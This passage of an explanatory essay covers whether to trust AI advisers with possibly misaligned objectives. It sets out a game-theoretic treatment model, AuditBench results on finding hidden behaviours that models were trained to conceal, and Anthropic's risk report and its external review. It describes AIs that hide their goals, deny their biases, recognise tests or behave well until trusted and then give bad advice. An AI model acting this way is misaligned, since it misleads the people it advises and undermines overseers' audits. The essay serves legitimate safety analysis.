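Their example gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, 25% have the attribute, and the AI's objective is to get as many patients treated as possible, perhaps because its developer earns money from each treatment. The table compares this AI's effect with those of an aligned AI and a hostile one.

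| Patients with the attribute who need treatment | Aligned AI | AI that favours treatment | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 25%, the same as other patients | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| None | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The AI that favours treatment always recommends it for everyone with the attribute, since it cannot get anyone else treated. When the attribute identifies the right patients, this happens to be perfect advice, whereas a hostile AI would hide the connection and nobody would be treated. In the other two cases, the two AIs do equal harm. An AI whose objective is to minimise treatment would never make the designer worse off than having no AI, because without advice she treats nobody in this group.

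If the three cases in the table are equally likely, trusting the AI is beneficial on average as long as the chance that it favours treatment is below 67%. If the misaligned AI is hostile, the limit is 40%. That is lower than the 50% limit in Fudenberg and Liang's example because they assume that the attribute is as useful as possible when the AI is aligned. The 50% limit is therefore a poor guide unless the designer knows both what a misaligned AI would want and how useful the attribute is likely to be.

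The model also covers only a single decision. In the worst case, none of the treated patients benefit, and a hospital that followed them up would soon notice. The hospital could start with a few patients and expand the programme if they did well. But a hostile AI that expected this might give good advice at first, like the enemy in Sobel's model, and give bad advice once the hospital relied on it for more patients.

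Knowing the AI's objective could only help the designer in this model. She would trust an aligned AI and ignore a hostile one. In the group where 25% need treatment, her expected gain would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 at α = 0.2, and from 0 to 0.125 at α = 0.5. Disclosure would not destroy any useful information, because a hostile AI's advice, like a stock promoter's ratings, contains none.

### How well auditors can find a hidden objective

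The simplest way to learn an AI's objective is to ask, but the answer is cheap talk. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator can do better. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered users, for example, while others were secretly loyal to a particular country or opposed AI regulation. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

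The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then offered up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When it could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful tool, a second AI that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

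Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time if the model had learned the behaviour from written descriptions of it. It did much worse if the model had learned from examples of the behaviour. Models trained more effectively not to confess were also harder to investigate. In a real audit, an auditor who does not know how a model acquired its bias cannot tell which success rate applies.

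Behaviours that appeared in ordinary conversation, such as flattery and self-promotion, were easy to find. A bias that affects advice only on certain subjects could be much harder to detect, although it might matter more. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. An automated tool that held longer test conversations raised the figure for deference to 41 but lowered the figure for animal welfare to 37. An audit that relies on one method may therefore miss biases that another method would find.

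A rough calculation shows how much such an audit might help the designer in Fudenberg and Liang's model. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is misaligned, so she would not use it. If an audit detects 35.5% of misaligned AIs and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 49%, barely low enough for her to use the AI. If the audit detects 58%, a clean result lowers the chance to 39%.

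These figures probably overstate how well an audit would work in practice. The investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could guess ten times. A real auditor does not know whether there is anything to find, and ten guesses about an aligned model would include false alarms. A stronger investigator might find more than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model, but a more capable target might also hide more.

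Behaviour in tests is harder to interpret if the AI can tell that it is being tested. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues (2024) to give an AI many tasks without revealing which are real. A misaligned AI must then either behave well on the real tasks too or risk exposure. In theory this can solve the problem completely, but only if the AI can neither tell the tests from the real tasks nor remember enough from one task to the next.

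### What companies and reviewers can establish today

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of alignment.

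Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the way these models were trained, and the results of alignment tests. Taken separately, two of these reasons support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. But if misaligned models could recognise tests and behave well in them, several of the four reasons might fail at once.

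Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. That kind of misalignment is closest to the biases of human advisers, who usually give good advice except where their own interests are involved.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the company's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR states that it made minor changes in response to the company's feedback and that its conclusions did not change.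 Readers still have to trust both organisations on this. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the reviewers questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's argument relies partly on its models being unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", though it concedes that these may be stronger than it believes. Limited capabilities protect people as a rare attribute protects the designer in Fudenberg and Liang's model. They reduce the harm a misaligned AI could do without making the AI more likely to be aligned, and this protection weakens as models become more capable.
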